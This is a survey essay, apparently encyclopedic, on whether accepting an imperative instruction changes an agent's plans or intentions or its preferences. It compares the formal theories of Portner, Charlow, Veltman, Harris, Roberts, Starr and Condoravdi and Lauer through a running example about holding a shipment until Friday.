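# Whether Accepting an Instruction Changes an Agent's Plans or Its Preferences

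## What is in dispute when someone accepts an instruction

When one person tells another to do something and the other agrees, something changes before anyone acts, but linguists and philosophers disagree about what. Some hold that the hearer forms an intention, or more broadly that a plan changes. Others hold that a preference changes, so that one course of events now ranks above another. The disagreement belongs to both the study of imperative sentences and the study of practical rationality, which is about what someone with given aims and beliefs ought to decide and do. It also bears on artificial agents, since people direct many of them with instructions.

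Suppose a manager tells her assistant to hold a shipment until Friday. The assistant would rather ship it today, but he agrees, and the shipment stays in the warehouse.

An intention, as philosophers use the word, is a commitment to do something. It settles what to do, and further planning can start from it. Once the assistant has settled on Friday, for example, he can rebook the courier. A plan is an organised set of intentions, usually with gaps and often with conditional parts (if the courier has no van on Friday, use the other firm). A preference is a ranking of one alternative above another, and it need not lead to any action. The assistant may prefer a dry weekend to a wet one, though he can't change the weather.

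He also starts out preferring to ship today, which makes the case awkward for anyone who thinks his agreement is a new preference for holding the shipment. If asked what he prefers now, he might well say that he would still rather send it but has agreed to wait.

### Understanding, accepting and complying

The assistant understands the manager once he knows what she is telling him to do, but he could still refuse. He accepts the instruction when he adopts it, and he complies when he carries it out. The outcome she wants can also happen without his acceptance. If he refuses and the van then breaks down, the shipment still waits until Friday.

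The philosopher Harris (2021) opens *Imperative inference and practical rationality* with a scene in a bar which shows that understanding an instruction, accepting it and complying with it are different things. The speaker says "Buy me a drink", and the hearer nods but does nothing. The speaker adds that the hearer can't buy the drink without going to the bar. "Right!", says the hearer, still not moving, until the speaker says, "So go to the bar!" The hearer has clearly understood and clearly not complied. Whether he has accepted the instruction is harder to tell, because people also nod just to show that they have heard. But acceptance would expose him to a criticism that understanding alone would not. If he intends to buy the drink and believes that he must go to the bar to do it, then on Harris's view he is irrational unless he also intends to go to the bar.

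*Notes on imperatives*, by the logician Veltman (2018), formally defines acceptance in terms of updates. An update is the change that a sentence makes to the state of mind of anyone who takes it in. A state already accepts a sentence if updating with that sentence leaves the state unchanged. Once an assistant has accepted a manager's instruction, repeating it changes nothing further. "Acceptance" can therefore mean either the event of accepting an instruction or the resulting state, and the dispute between plans and preferences concerns both. Veltman leaves the speaker's authority out of the sentence's meaning. A command means the same from a manager as from a passer-by, although whether we accept it depends heavily on who gives it.

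The assistant's reluctance is not unusual. Veltman tentatively suggests that someone who is told to do something normally prefers not to do it, or at least would not have chosen to do it unprompted. Otherwise there would be little need to tell them.

### Why an imperative is neither true nor false

An imperative is a sentence in the grammatical form that people use to tell someone to do something. In *Imperatives*, the linguist Kaufmann (2019) explains that English marks this form chiefly by leaving out the subject, while Japanese uses a verb ending and Korean uses a particle at the end of the sentence. An instruction is what a speaker conveys when she uses an imperative, or an equivalent, to direct someone's action. The manager could have given the same instruction by saying "I need that shipment here until Friday", which is not an imperative.

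A speaker can also utter an imperative without instructing anyone. The linguist Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, imagines a tenant who asks what the landlady demands and is told, "Pay your rent by Monday, and keep your bicycle out of the hallway." The person who answers is only passing on the landlady's demands. Kaufmann warns that philosophers and AI researchers often define "imperative" by its function and study the logic of commanding, whatever form the command takes. Their results may not apply to the grammatical form.

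If the assistant ships today after all, he has disobeyed the manager, but nobody will accuse her of having spoken falsely. Roberts gives the example of someone who asks how to get to Harlem and is told "Take the A-train." Replying "That's false!" would be very odd, but "No, take the M4 bus" is fine, because it rejects the advice and offers other advice in its place. The German logician Gottlob Frege had already drawn the distinction. Kaufmann reports that Frege did not want to deny that an imperative sentence has a sense, but thought the question of truth could not arise for that sense.

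Some philosophers dissent and treat imperatives as true or false. In 1970 David Lewis proposed treating "Eat your vegetables" as a paraphrase of "I command that you eat your vegetables", which is true if the speaker is giving that command. Others take "Leave!" to express the same proposition as "You should leave!" Charlow, in *The Meaning of Imperatives*, points out that the oddity of replying "That's false!" to an imperative does not refute either proposal, since a theorist may use a technical notion of truth that everyday talk does not reflect. He rejects Lewis's proposal because people also use imperatives to permit ("Go ahead, take the day off"), to invite and to wish each other well, without commanding anything.

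This section can leave the dispute over truth open, because it is independent of the dispute about plans and preferences. In *A preference semantics for imperatives*, Starr (2020) argues against the "You should leave" analysis, but he grants that on both that analysis and his own, the key effect of an imperative is to change an ordering of possibilities.

### Possible worlds and what the parties take for granted

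To explain what an instruction changes if it does not add a truth, most of these authors borrow a model of assertion that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published in 1978. In this model, a possible world is a complete way that things might be. At any point in a conversation, the parties take certain things for granted, and the context set is the set of worlds compatible with all of them. An assertion shrinks this set if the others accept it.

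Starr illustrates this with two facts, whether Alice ran and whether Bob ran, which give four worlds. The shipment case also gives four worlds, depending on whether the customer's warehouse is shut today and whether the assistant holds the shipment until Friday. Before anyone speaks, all four are open. The manager then says, "The customer's warehouse is shut today", and the assistant believes her.

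| World | Customer's warehouse today | What the assistant does | Still in the context set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shut | Holds the shipment | Yes |
| 2 | Shut | Ships today | Yes |
| 3 | Open | Holds the shipment | No |
| 4 | Open | Ships today | No |

Now she says, "Hold the shipment until Friday." Unlike the remark about the warehouse, this leaves worlds 1 and 2 in place, because they both know that the assistant could still ship, which is why she tells him not to. Striking out world 2 would mean they took it for granted that he will hold the shipment, as if she had made a forecast. The instruction must therefore change something other than which worlds remain. In Starr's model, the parties now rank world 1 above world 2. In Veltman's, an entry to make "the assistant holds the shipment" true goes on a to-do list. A plan consists of one or more such lists, and the agent may choose between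 them.

The context set records what the parties jointly assume for the purposes of their exchange, which can differ from what each privately believes. For example, the assistant might suspect that the customer is open after all but not challenge the remark. Likewise, what the parties jointly treat as the thing to do can differ from what the assistant privately wants or intends.

### Three questions that run together

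The question of what an instruction changes can therefore be about the sentence's meaning, the conversation's shared record, or the hearer's mind. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions.

Roberts keeps them furthest apart. She takes the meaning of an imperative to be its realization conditions, that is, what would have to happen for the addressee to count as having done the thing, in the circumstances where it applies. That meaning alone doesn't oblige anyone; the obligation comes with acceptance, which changes a shared scoreboard. The scoreboard holds the propositions that the parties treat as true, the questions they are trying to answer, and each party's publicly evident goals. When the assistant agrees, holding the shipment joins his evident goals, and he is publicly committed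 to it. On Roberts's account, adopting such a plan also displays an intention, and she follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in denying that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. Her scoreboard still includes preferences, because it orders each person's goals by priority. A pupil whose teacher says "Finish your homework" therefore need not finish it at the risk of his life.

For Starr, the meaning of the sentence is a rule that changes one body of preferences into another by adding a new ranking. These are the preferences that the parties hold mutually for the purposes of the exchange. He explicitly says that speech acts do not directly affect anyone's private commitments. An utterance's effect on those commitments depends on social and contextual factors outside the sentence's meaning. Read strictly, then, he does not claim that the assistant has stopped wanting to ship today.

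According to Harris, a speaker who uses an imperative to direct someone is trying to get that person to form an intention, and the sentence encodes the intention as evidence of what she wants. Communication succeeds if the hearer recognises how she means to change his mind, whether or not it changes. Veltman also locates the change in the hearer, but he formalises it using a plan, defined as a set of to-do lists, while Harris uses intentions and the standards of rationality that govern them.

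Put this way, Starr and Harris could both be right. The manager and the assistant might jointly rank holding above shipping while the assistant forms an intention to hold and still wishes he could ship. The two accounts conflict when one tries to get from the shared ranking to an explanation of what the assistant does. Starr sometimes makes that step, as in his example of a traveller who asks which bus to take and hears "Take the number 10 bus." If the speaker has the authority, he writes, the traveller will come to prefer the worlds in which she takes that bus, and a rational agent with that preference can be expected to take it. Here the preference is the traveller's own and explains her choice. The step is easy in her case because she wanted to be told. It is much less obvious that the preferences of the assistant, who did not want to be told, have changed at all.

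### What could tell the answers apart

On the plan answer, someone who accepts an instruction takes on a commitment to act. *Directives and intentions* presents a particularly strong version of this view, in which a speaker who uses an imperative directly proposes such a commitment and only indirectly conveys what ought to have priority. On the preference answer, accepting an instruction ranks one alternative above another, and the action follows because rational agents choose the highest-ranked alternative. If nothing disrupts the arrangement, both answers predict the same action, so seeing the instruction carried out favours neither. Evidence that distinguishes them has to come from cases where something does disrupt it.

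New information can change what someone has to do without a new instruction. In Starr's example, a child has one more chore to do, and his father says, "Take out the trash or wash the dishes!" The child then finds that his brother emptied the bin last night, so he has to wash the dishes. Starr thinks this favours his model, which combines facts and rankings in a single structure, so that a change in the facts alters the ranking without further rules. He concedes that theories based on plans or to-do lists could also explain the case, with additions.

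Suppose instead that the assistant learns that a colleague has already sent the shipment. Harris holds that it is irrational to intend what one believes will not happen, so the assistant must give up the intention. An everyday preference can remain, and the assistant may well wish that the boxes were still there. This distinguishes intentions from everyday preferences, but not from Starr's preferences, which cover only possibilities that the parties still regard as open.

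The two answers differ on what goes wrong when orders conflict. Suppose the head of sales tells the assistant, "Ship today", while the manager's instruction stands. Every one of these theories treats the combination as faulty. In Starr's model, the assistant can accept both orders and hold both rankings, but the rankings form a cycle, so the assistant can't use them to choose. In Veltman's, accepting the second order destroys the plan the assistant had and leaves no usable one.

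Another case is the countermand, an instruction that cancels or reverses an earlier one. An hour after giving the order, the manager says, "Forget what I said about Friday." Presumably the assistant ships at once, and gladly. This is easy to explain on the plan answer, because he drops the intention to hold and acts on the wish to ship, which he had all along. If accepting the instruction had replaced that wish with a preference for holding, we would have to explain where the wish was in the meantime and what brought it back. A defender of the preference answer can avoid this difficulty by saying that acceptance only added a ranking to the shared record and left the assistant's own wishes alone. But the defender must then explain why, for that hour, he acted on the shared ranking and not on his own.

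## Instructions as changes to a plan

The theories on which accepting an instruction changes a plan take much of their idea of a plan from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The book is about what intentions contribute to practical reasoning that beliefs and desires do not, and it is not about imperatives.

An assistant who has agreed to hold a shipment until Friday stops weighing the reasons for shipping against the reasons for holding, unless something new comes up. His intention also gives him new things to work out, such as where to keep the boxes until then, and reduces the options he has to consider. If he plans to keep the boxes in the loading bay and another firm asks to rent it on Thursday, he can refuse without comparing the rent with the advantages of holding the shipment. Bratman describes intentions as a filter that normally keeps us from weighing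 options incompatible with what we already intend.

Bratman gives two reasons why creatures like us need such commitments. We have limited time and attention, so it helps to decide on Monday what to do on Friday, when there may be no time to think. We also have to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves. Harris gives the example of two friends who have a joint plan to buy five books. They can't each intend to buy three, and they will buy five only if each has accurate beliefs about what the other intends. Instructions can serve both purposes. The assistant doesn't need to think through the customer's opening hours if the manager has already done so, and once the assistant has agreed, the manager can tell the customer when to expect the boxes.

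Plans of this kind have structure as well as gaps. Roberts explains that some goals serve others, as finishing one part of a paper serves finishing the whole paper. Each of the formal theories below keeps some of these features and drops others.

### From a list to a plan

The linguist Paul Portner proposed perhaps the simplest formal version in papers of 2004 and 2007. On his theory, an imperative denotes a property, which is something that can be true of a person or thing. "Hold the shipment until Friday" denotes the property of holding the shipment until Friday, with the restriction that only the addressee can have it. Each party to a conversation has a To-Do List, a record of what that person has publicly undertaken to do. If the assistant accepts the instruction, the property joins his list. Charlow (2013), in *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives*, gives the rule in a form that amounts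 to this:

*new To-Do List = old To-Do List ∪ {the property that the imperative denotes}*

Portner explains an imperative's force as an order by a general link between kinds of meaning and kinds of use, because the property it denotes is not itself an order. A declarative sentence denotes a proposition, and speakers standardly offer propositions for the parties to take for granted. An imperative denotes a property of the addressee, and speakers standardly offer such properties for the addressee's To-Do List. The list determines which possibilities count as better, and this ranking explains why "You should hold the shipment" is true once the assistant has accepted the instruction. Roberts, in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, adds that Portner distinguishes types of list for duties, wishes and goals, so a command and a piece of advice can go on different lists.

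Charlow agrees that imperatives are about planning, but on his theory an imperative expresses a property of plans rather than adding an item to anything. "Hold the shipment until Friday" expresses the property a plan has if it requires the assistant to hold the shipment. An imperative is therefore like a predicate. "Red" is neither true nor false on its own but is true of some things, and an imperative likewise holds of some plans. "You should hold the shipment", by contrast, can be false because it makes a claim about one particular plan.

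To say what a plan requires, Charlow represents it as a set of descriptions of actions and uses the set to rank possible worlds. One world is at least as good as another if the agent performs in it every planned action that he performs in the other. The best worlds are those that no other world improves on. A plan requires an action only if the agent performs it in all the best worlds, and allows it only if he performs it in at least one. (Charlow stops at "only if" because a full definition would have to deal with puzzles about either-or instructions.)

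Suppose the assistant plans to hold the shipment and rebook the courier. The best worlds are those where he does both, and the worst are those where he does neither. Worlds where he only holds the shipment and worlds where he only rebooks the courier fall in between. These don't rank against each other, since each includes a planned action that the other lacks. He holds the shipment in all the best worlds, so his plan meets the condition for requiring him to do so.

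If "ship today" is now added to the plan, he can't both ship today and hold, so there are two kinds of best world, one where he holds and rebooks and one where he ships and rebooks. The plan no longer requires holding, because he doesn't hold in all of the best worlds. On Portner's theory, however, holding would still be on the To-Do List. One of Charlow's objections to Portner is therefore that an action can be on the list while the list permits the agent not to do it. Portner knows this and uses it in his account of permission. Charlow finds it close to contradictory, since an instruction to do something always clashes with permission not to do it.

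Charlow needs plans to be abstract objects, not states of mind, to derive a contradiction from "Hold the shipment" together with "You may ship today." The instruction requires that the assistant hold the shipment in every best world, the permission requires a best world in which he doesn't, and no ranking can satisfy both. If imperatives expressed states of mind, we could not derive the contradiction, because it is irrational but possible for a muddled assistant to have decided to hold the shipment and still be content to ship it.

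Another way to state the idea uses what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls a hyperplan, a plan so complete that it settles what to do in every contingency. We can represent it as a function that takes the set of live worlds, the ones the agent still regards as open, and returns the set of worlds the agent is to realise. An imperative expresses the property that a hyperplan has if the agent performs the action in every world it returns. When the assistant believes that the customer's warehouse is shut, the live worlds are world 1, where he holds, and world 2, where he ships. A hyperplan that fits the manager's instruction takes these two worlds and returns only world 1. The notation shows that what to do depends on what the agent knows. No person with limited time could have a hyperplan, which is an idealisation of a Bratman-style plan with all the gaps filled in.

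Neither version explains how the assistant gets from his old plan to one that requires holding. Portner has complained that Charlow's theory defines no particular update. Charlow agrees that it doesn't, but he doesn't consider this a flaw. He thinks a sentence conveys only a minimal instruction about what one's plan should be like, and that how to revise a plan rationally is a question for another field, much as semantics does not explain how to revise one's beliefs after a surprising assertion. This division of labour is reasonable for someone who studies meaning, but it leaves someone who wants to know what acceptance is with a description of the state the assistant ends up in and no account of how he got there.

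### Building a plan one instruction at a time

Veltman treats an instruction as a change to an agent's plan, which he defines using to-do lists. A to-do list is a set of entries that each pair a simple sentence with "true" or "false". Pairing "the assistant ships today" with "false" means that the assistant must make sure not to ship today. A list is consistent if it never pairs the same sentence with both values. A plan is a set of consistent lists, none of which is wholly contained in another. The agent may pick any list in the plan but must then carry out everything on it.

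Two extreme cases, the minimal plan and the absurd plan, are easy to confuse, especially because Veltman calls each of them "the empty plan" at different points. The minimal plan contains one list with nothing on it, so the agent can satisfy it by doing as he likes. The absurd plan contains no lists, so the agent cannot satisfy it.

The rule for a simple instruction is to add its entry to every list in the plan, remove any list that has become inconsistent, and then remove any list that contains all of another. For "and", we apply the rule to one half and then to the other. For "or", we apply each half separately to the original plan and pool the resulting lists. For "not", we swap "true" and "false".

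Veltman's worked example starts with the minimal plan and adds "q or r", then "not p", then "q". For example, *q* could be "the assistant emails the customer", *r* "the assistant phones the customer" and *p* "the assistant ships today".

| Stage | Lists in the plan | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal plan | One list with no entries | Anything |
| After "q or r" | {q: true} and {r: true} | Choose between emailing and phoning |
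| After "not p" | {q: true, p: false} and {r: true, p: false} | The same choice, but without shipping today |
| After "q" | {q: true, p: false} | Email the customer and not ship today |

The stages before the last need little explanation. "Email or phone" produces two lists because the assistant may do either, and "don't ship today" goes on both because it applies whichever he chooses.

The instruction to email then changes nothing on the email list, which already has that entry. Adding it to the phone list gives {r: true, p: false, q: true}, on which the assistant emails, phones and doesn't ship. This list is consistent, but it contains everything on the email list plus a phone call. Veltman's rule discards it so that the plan requires no more of the assistant than his instructions do. He may still phone, but the plan no longer has an entry for it.

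Veltman proves that updating a plan with an instruction is equivalent to merging that plan with the small plan the instruction would have produced from nothing. In this sense an instruction is a fragment of a plan, which the hearer fits into the rest. When an instruction doesn't fit, the update yields the absurd plan.

The lists can be short because they omit whatever the instructions leave open. Suppose instead that every list had to mark each of *p*, *q* and *r* as something to do or not to do. The assistant would start with eight lists. "Email or phone" would leave six, "don't ship today" three, and "email" two, one with a phone call and one without. Accepting an instruction would then only eliminate lists, just as accepting an assertion only eliminates worlds. Veltman shows that his rules reduce to this procedure when plans are complete. Incomplete lists are closer to Bratman's plans,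 because the assistant needn't decide whether to phone before he has a reason to.

Veltman then combines plans with information. In his full model, a state of mind is a set of triples, each made up of a way the world may now be, a plan for that case and a possible future. A description such as "The warehouse is shut" removes triples in which the world now doesn't fit it, a prediction removes triples in which the future doesn't fit it, and an imperative changes the plan. But Veltman stipulates that in every possible future the agent carries out one of the lists in the plan. Someone who accepts "Hold the shipment" is therefore left only with futures in which he holds it, so his state also supports the prediction that he will. The stipulation is a strong assumption, because people often accept an instruction while doubting that they will manage it.

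### Intentions within the limits of belief

Harris retells an example of Bratman's that shows the difficulty. A man wakes to find that a tree has fallen across his driveway. He intends to move it himself, though he thinks he will probably fail, and he plans to call an arborist if he can't. Any model of his plan must allow for a future in which the tree stays where it is.

Harris allows for this with what he calls cognitive models. In the basic version, a model has a belief state, which is the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes, and an intention state, which is the set compatible with everything the agent intends. The intention state must lie within the belief state and contain at least one world. The agent believes whatever is true in every world of the belief state, and intends whatever is true in every world of the intention state. The man with the tree has worlds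 in his belief state where he fails to move it, but none in his intention state.

Suppose the assistant at first intended to ship today. His belief state contains worlds 1 and 2, because he thinks he could do either, and his intention state contains only world 2. When he accepts the instruction, his belief state stays the same and his intention state changes to contain only world 1. The model doesn't represent his wish to ship today, either before or after he accepts the instruction.

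The requirement that intentions stay within beliefs does a surprising amount of work. In the scene at the bar, the hearer accepts "Buy me a drink" and believes that he can't buy it without going to the bar. We can derive the conclusion in three steps:

1. He buys the drink in every world in his intention state, since that is what it is to intend to buy it.
2. Every world in his intention state is also in his belief state, and in every world in his belief state where he buys the drink, he goes to the bar.
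3. So he goes to the bar in every world in his intention state, which means that he intends to go.

This is means-end coherence, the requirement to intend whatever one believes is necessary to achieve what one intends. It also follows that the agent can't intend to buy the drink if he is certain that he won't. No world would be in both his belief state and an intention to buy it, so his intention state would be empty, which Harris doesn't permit. For the same reason, the agent can't have two intentions that he believes he can't carry out together.

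The man who nods and doesn't move may not have formed the intention to go to the bar, in which case no cognitive model fits him. Harris accepts this and adds that presumably no actual human mind fits one exactly, because the models describe ideally rational agents. They are therefore better for showing what accepting an instruction commits someone to than for describing everyone who accepts one. Harris also explains conflict between instructions differently from Charlow. For Harris, "Buy me a drink" and "Don't buy me a drink" strike us as inconsistent because it would be irrational to intend both, whereas Charlow wants a contradiction that doesn't depend on anyone's rationality.

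The models are simple, but they represent agents as intending everything they believe. Because the intention state lies within the belief state, anything true throughout the belief state is also true throughout the intention state. An assistant who believes that the customer's warehouse is shut therefore counts as intending that it be shut. Harris concedes that the models oversimplify, and mentions that they represent agents as intending all necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic. The warehouse case is more awkward, because intending something is supposed to prompt a search for ways to achieve it, and the assistant isn't looking for ways to keep the warehouse shut.

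Cognitive models also contain back-up plans. A model is a ranked set of options, each pairing a way the agent's beliefs might turn out with what he would then intend. The top-ranked options form Plan A, which alone determines his belief and intention states. An option is in effect one entry in a hyperplan, but a model needs only the options the agent has thought of. For the man with the tree, Plan A is to move it himself, and calling the arborist is a lower-ranked option.

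### Goals on a shared record

The assistant might say "Fine" to the manager while secretly intending to ship the boxes as soon as she leaves. On Harris's view, he has not accepted the instruction, because he hasn't formed the intention to hold the shipment. Roberts would say he has accepted it, because the shared scoreboard now includes holding the shipment among his publicly evident goals.

Roberts's record of goals has more structure than a To-Do List. Each party has a separate set of goals, and every goal is conditional, a commitment to achieve something if certain circumstances arise. In her earlier version of the theory, a goal is explicitly a pair of a condition and an aim. Some goals serve others, as holding the shipment might serve the goal of delivering when the customer is open, and some belong together as steps in a plan. The agent's priorities put the goals in a partial order,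 so some goals outrank others while some pairs have no ranking.

The connections between goals affect how long an agent keeps each one. When an agent accepts an instruction, carrying it out whenever it applies becomes one of his goals. He drops that goal once he has achieved it, once it turns out to be impracticable, or once he has achieved or abandoned the larger goals it served. A bare list of goals isn't enough to apply the last condition, because it doesn't show what each goal was for.

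The instruction applies in future circumstances where the action is feasible and fits the agent's goals better than not doing it would. Roberts judges this by the goals the agent has when the time comes, not those he had when he agreed. Much therefore depends on the situation. In one of her examples, a boss tells an employee who is often late, "Tomorrow get to work on time!" The employee wants to keep his job, and pleasing the boss serves that goal, so the sentence works as a command. In another, a hostess says "Have a cookie" to a guest who wants to be polite and may want a cookie. Both also want to avoid imposing on each other, so the sentence works as an invitation, perhaps with a little pressure. The grammatical form means the same thing in both cases.

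### What the sentence means and what the situation adds

These theories all connect imperatives with plans or goals, but they disagree about how much of that connection is part of the sentence's meaning. Pragmatics, in the right-hand column, is the study of what speakers convey beyond the meaning of their sentences, through the situation and their evident purposes.

| Theory | What the imperative means | What acceptance changes | What is left to pragmatics |
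|---|---|---|---|
| Portner | A property that only the addressee can have | The addressee's To-Do List | The step from the property to the list, and the type of list |
| Charlow | The property of being a plan that requires the action | The hearer's plan, by no fixed rule | The speaker's purpose; rational revision of the plan belongs to a separate theory |
| Veltman | A rule for updating plans | The hearer's plan | The speaker's authority, and whether the utterance is a command, advice or a request |
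| Harris | An intention, represented as a property of cognitive models | The hearer's intention state | The hearer's recognition that the speaker wants to produce that intention |
| Roberts | What would count as the addressee's carrying it out | The addressee's goals on the shared record | The directing itself, and any obligation |

Roberts has a good argument for keeping the act of directing out of the meaning. Suppose someone says, "John said eat his share of the chicken." The sentence contains an imperative clause aimed at the hearer, but the speaker is only reporting what John said. If directing were part of the clause's meaning, it should be present here too. Roberts makes this objection in her earlier paper to the 2011 version of Charlow's theory, which built the directing into the sentence.

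Harris has an argument for the other side, based on sentences such as "Buy me a drink and I'll find us a table", in which "and" joins an imperative to a declarative. Linguists widely agree that "and" can only join expressions with the same kind of meaning. On Portner's theory the imperative denotes a property and the declarative denotes a proposition, so the sentence should be faulty, but it isn't. Harris notes that Roberts's theory has the same problem. If the imperative stands for an intention and the declarative for a belief, both stand for states of mind, so "and" can join them.

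Harris can probably account for the report about John too. He starts with the same sort of property as Portner, then uses a grammatically optional element, which he calls a mood marker, to turn it into an intention. A speaker who says "Buy me a drink" or "Buy me a drink and I'll find us a table" needs the marker to show what she wants, but it can be absent from a report of what John said. The weakness is that the words don't show whether the marker is present, so we have to infer this from whether the sentence would make sense without it.

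Imperatives that don't direct anyone are harder to treat as changes to a plan. Veltman claims that the same update rules apply to commands, warnings, invitations and even curses such as "Drop dead!", and that only the situation differs. He adds a sincerity rule that a speaker should use an imperative only if she really wants the hearer to comply. Someone who shouts "Drop dead!" usually doesn't want that, and the hearer is unlikely to add it to a to-do list, so pragmatics would have to undo most of the update. Roberts sets aside wishes such as "Enjoy the movie!" as a separate mood, which some languages mark with its own form and English expresses with the imperative. Harris treats directions such as "Take the A train" as indirect, since the speaker acts as if giving an order so as to tell the hearer how to get uptown.

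### Rankings inside plans

Most of these accounts include a ranking, though the name "plan theories" may suggest otherwise. Portner uses the To-Do List to rank possibilities, and Charlow derives a ranking of worlds from the actions in a plan. Harris ranks options, and Roberts ranks goals by priority. Only Veltman's basic model gives all the lists in a plan equal rank.

A ranking is useful when the best outcome is no longer available. Take two plans the assistant might have, represented in Charlow's way. One contains two separate actions, holding the shipment and rebooking the courier. The other contains a single action that combines them. Both plans have the same best worlds, those in which he holds the shipment and rebooks the courier. Suppose the courier has no vans, so the assistant can't rebook. The first plan still ranks worlds where he holds the shipment above worlds where he doesn't,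 so he should still hold it. Under the second plan, he can't perform the only planned action, and holding the shipment ranks no higher than sending it.

The two plans differ in their rankings as well as their contents, so someone who thinks that an instruction changes a preference ordering could also describe the difference. But in Charlow's theory the ranking comes from the actions that the assistant plans, so an instruction changes the ranking by changing those actions, whereas in Starr's preference theory the instruction changes the ranking directly.

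## Instructions as changes to a preference ordering

Starr starts from preferences for two reasons. First, explaining how imperatives influence action requires an account of how rational agents decide what to do. On a standard account in decision theory, also used in AI and philosophy, agents form preferences between alternatives and choose accordingly. Second, preferences keep the theory simple, since one structure can hold both facts and rankings, as in the case of the child's chores.

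### Adding a pair to the ranking

Starr treats alternatives as propositions and represents each proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. A preference relation is a set of ordered pairs of alternatives, with the first alternative in each pair ranked above the second. The preferences are strict, which means roughly that someone who prefers one alternative to another would always choose it over the other.

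When the parties accept "Do A", they take all the worlds that are still live, divide them into those where A is true and those where it is false, and add the resulting pair:

*new relation = old relation ∪ {⟨live worlds where A is true, live worlds where A is false⟩}*

When the parties accept a declarative sentence, "B is the case", they instead remove the worlds where B is false from every alternative in every pair. If that leaves no worlds in the higher-ranked alternative of a pair, they discard the pair.

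The example below reuses Starr's four worlds for Alice and Bob. A capital letter means that the person runs and a small letter means that they don't, so Ab is the world where Alice runs and Bob doesn't. The symbol ∅ is the empty set, the alternative that is true in no world.

| Stage | Pairs in the preference relation | Live worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | {AB, Ab, aB, ab} over ∅ | All four |
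| After "Run, Alice!" | {AB, Ab, aB, ab} over ∅, and {AB, Ab} over {aB, ab} | All four |
| After "Bob is running" | {AB, aB} over ∅, and {AB} over {aB} | AB and aB |

The instruction to Alice adds a pair to the preference ordering and removes no worlds. The remark about Bob adds no pair, but it removes two worlds, which changes the preference about Alice so that it concerns only the worlds where Bob runs.

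The pair at the top of the table records which worlds are live. It represents only the trivial preference for the world's being some way over its being no way. But Starr defines the live worlds as all those that appear anywhere in the relation, so without this pair, parties who had no preferences yet would have no information either. This is one of his reasons for ranking sets of worlds instead of single worlds. Another is that sets let him distinguish someone who is indifferent between two alternatives, and ranks each of them only above ∅, from someone who irrationally ranks each above the other.

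The pairs also preserve the difference between two instructions and one, as planned actions do in Charlow's theory. "Hold the shipment" and "Rebook the courier" add two pairs, and if the assistant learns that the courier has no vans, it drops only the rebooking pair. A single instruction that covered both actions would add one pair, which the assistant would drop on learning the same thing. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the assistant has a plan or a preference.

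### What makes a ranking rational

To get from a preference relation to a decision, Starr defines a good choice as an alternative that ranks above at least one other and below none. After "Run, Alice!", her running ranks above her not running, so of the two, only her running is a good choice.

The full definition also excludes alternatives that entail something worse. Suppose the assistant accepts "Hold the shipment", and the head of sales then tells him, "Email the customer and ship today." The new pair ranks emailing and shipping above everything else he might do. Every world where he holds the shipment is in the lower half of that pair, so holding is no longer a good choice, even though it isn't the lower half itself.

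A rational preference relation must then meet three conditions, and so must every part of it:

1. There is at least one good choice.
2. The impossible alternative, ∅, isn't a good choice.
3. The good choices can all come true together.

Starr checks every part of the preference relation because an agent can have a good choice overall and still get stuck when her options narrow. Suppose an agent ranks walking above driving, but also ranks the bus above the train and the train above the bus. She has a good choice as long as she can walk. If the path floods, she is stuck, and she could have foreseen this. Checking the parts also deals with a side effect of the pair that records the live worlds. That pair always makes it a good choice that some live world or other comes about, so even someone with completely circular preferences would pass if we checked only the relation as a whole.

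Two requirements follow. A rational relation has no cycles, and it never ranks the impossible above anything. Starr uses the latter to explain why it is odd to say, "Unicorns don't exist. Bring me a unicorn!" Once the parties accept the first sentence, no live world has a unicorn in it, so the instruction would rank ∅ above everything that could happen. "The door is open. Open the door!" is odd for a different reason. It tries to rank all the live worlds above ∅, and that pair is already there. (Starr also considers a finer-grained account, on which the hearer would have to make the door open at some later time, and leaves the choice between the two explanations to further research.)

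Harris can also explain both examples, but to explain the door he would have to rely on the awkward result that people intend whatever they believe. Starr's version of that result is easier to accept, because ranking an open door above an impossibility isn't the same as wanting the door open.

It matters whether the assistant learns the facts before or after accepting the instruction, although Starr doesn't discuss this. If the assistant already knows that the shipment has gone when the manager says "Hold the shipment", accepting the instruction makes the relation irrational, as in the unicorn case. If he accepts the instruction first and then learns that the shipment has gone, the rule for declaratives discards the pair and leaves a rational relation. Starr writes that an instruction to do A is inconsistent with the information that A is false, but by his own rules this holds only if the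 information comes first. The result seems right to me, since in ordinary life an instruction lapses once it can no longer be carried out.

Because the parties hold these preferences jointly, Starr can give one meaning to imperatives used for very different purposes, such as "Try the felafel!", "Win a cruise to Jamaica!" and "Drop dead!" Each sentence ranks one alternative above another on the shared record. A separate theory, based on either the speaker's intentions or social norms, must explain whether the utterance is a suggestion, an advertisement or a curse. The drawback is that we can't infer what any one person wants from the ranking alone.

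### The speaker's effective preference

In *Imperatives: Meaning and Illocutionary Force*, the linguists Condoravdi and Lauer (2012) propose that someone who utters an imperative publicly commits herself to a preference for what it describes. The hearer's preferences and obligations are involved only in certain situations.

The preference an imperative expresses has to be of a special kind, because ordinary desires can conflict. Someone can reasonably want rain tomorrow so that a dull picnic is cancelled, and also want it to stay dry so that she can go hiking. But if she says "Please, rain tomorrow so the picnic gets cancelled!" and then "Please, don't rain tomorrow so I can go hiking!", she sounds as if she keeps changing her mind. An earlier talk, *Performing A Wish* (Condoravdi and Lauer 2009), listed other differences. A therapist can tell a client that he wants to leave his wife but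 doesn't know it yet, whereas nobody uses an imperative to express a preference she is unaware of. People can also want not to teach next term while knowing that they have to, but the preferences behind imperatives cover only what the speaker thinks could happen.

By 2012 they had a general account of the preferences that imperatives express. An agent has many sources of preference, including desires, moral principles and obligations, and these often pull in different directions. To act, she has to combine them into a single ranking, which Condoravdi and Lauer call her effective preference structure. It consists of a set of propositions *P* and a partial order on them, and it must be consistent in the following sense:

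*for any X ⊆ P, if ⋂X = ∅, then there are p and q in X such that p < q*

In words, if some of the things she prefers can't all come true, at least one of them must rank below another. She can keep two conflicting preferences as long as she decides which matters more. The condition also covers larger groups, such as three meetings when she has time for any two but not all three.

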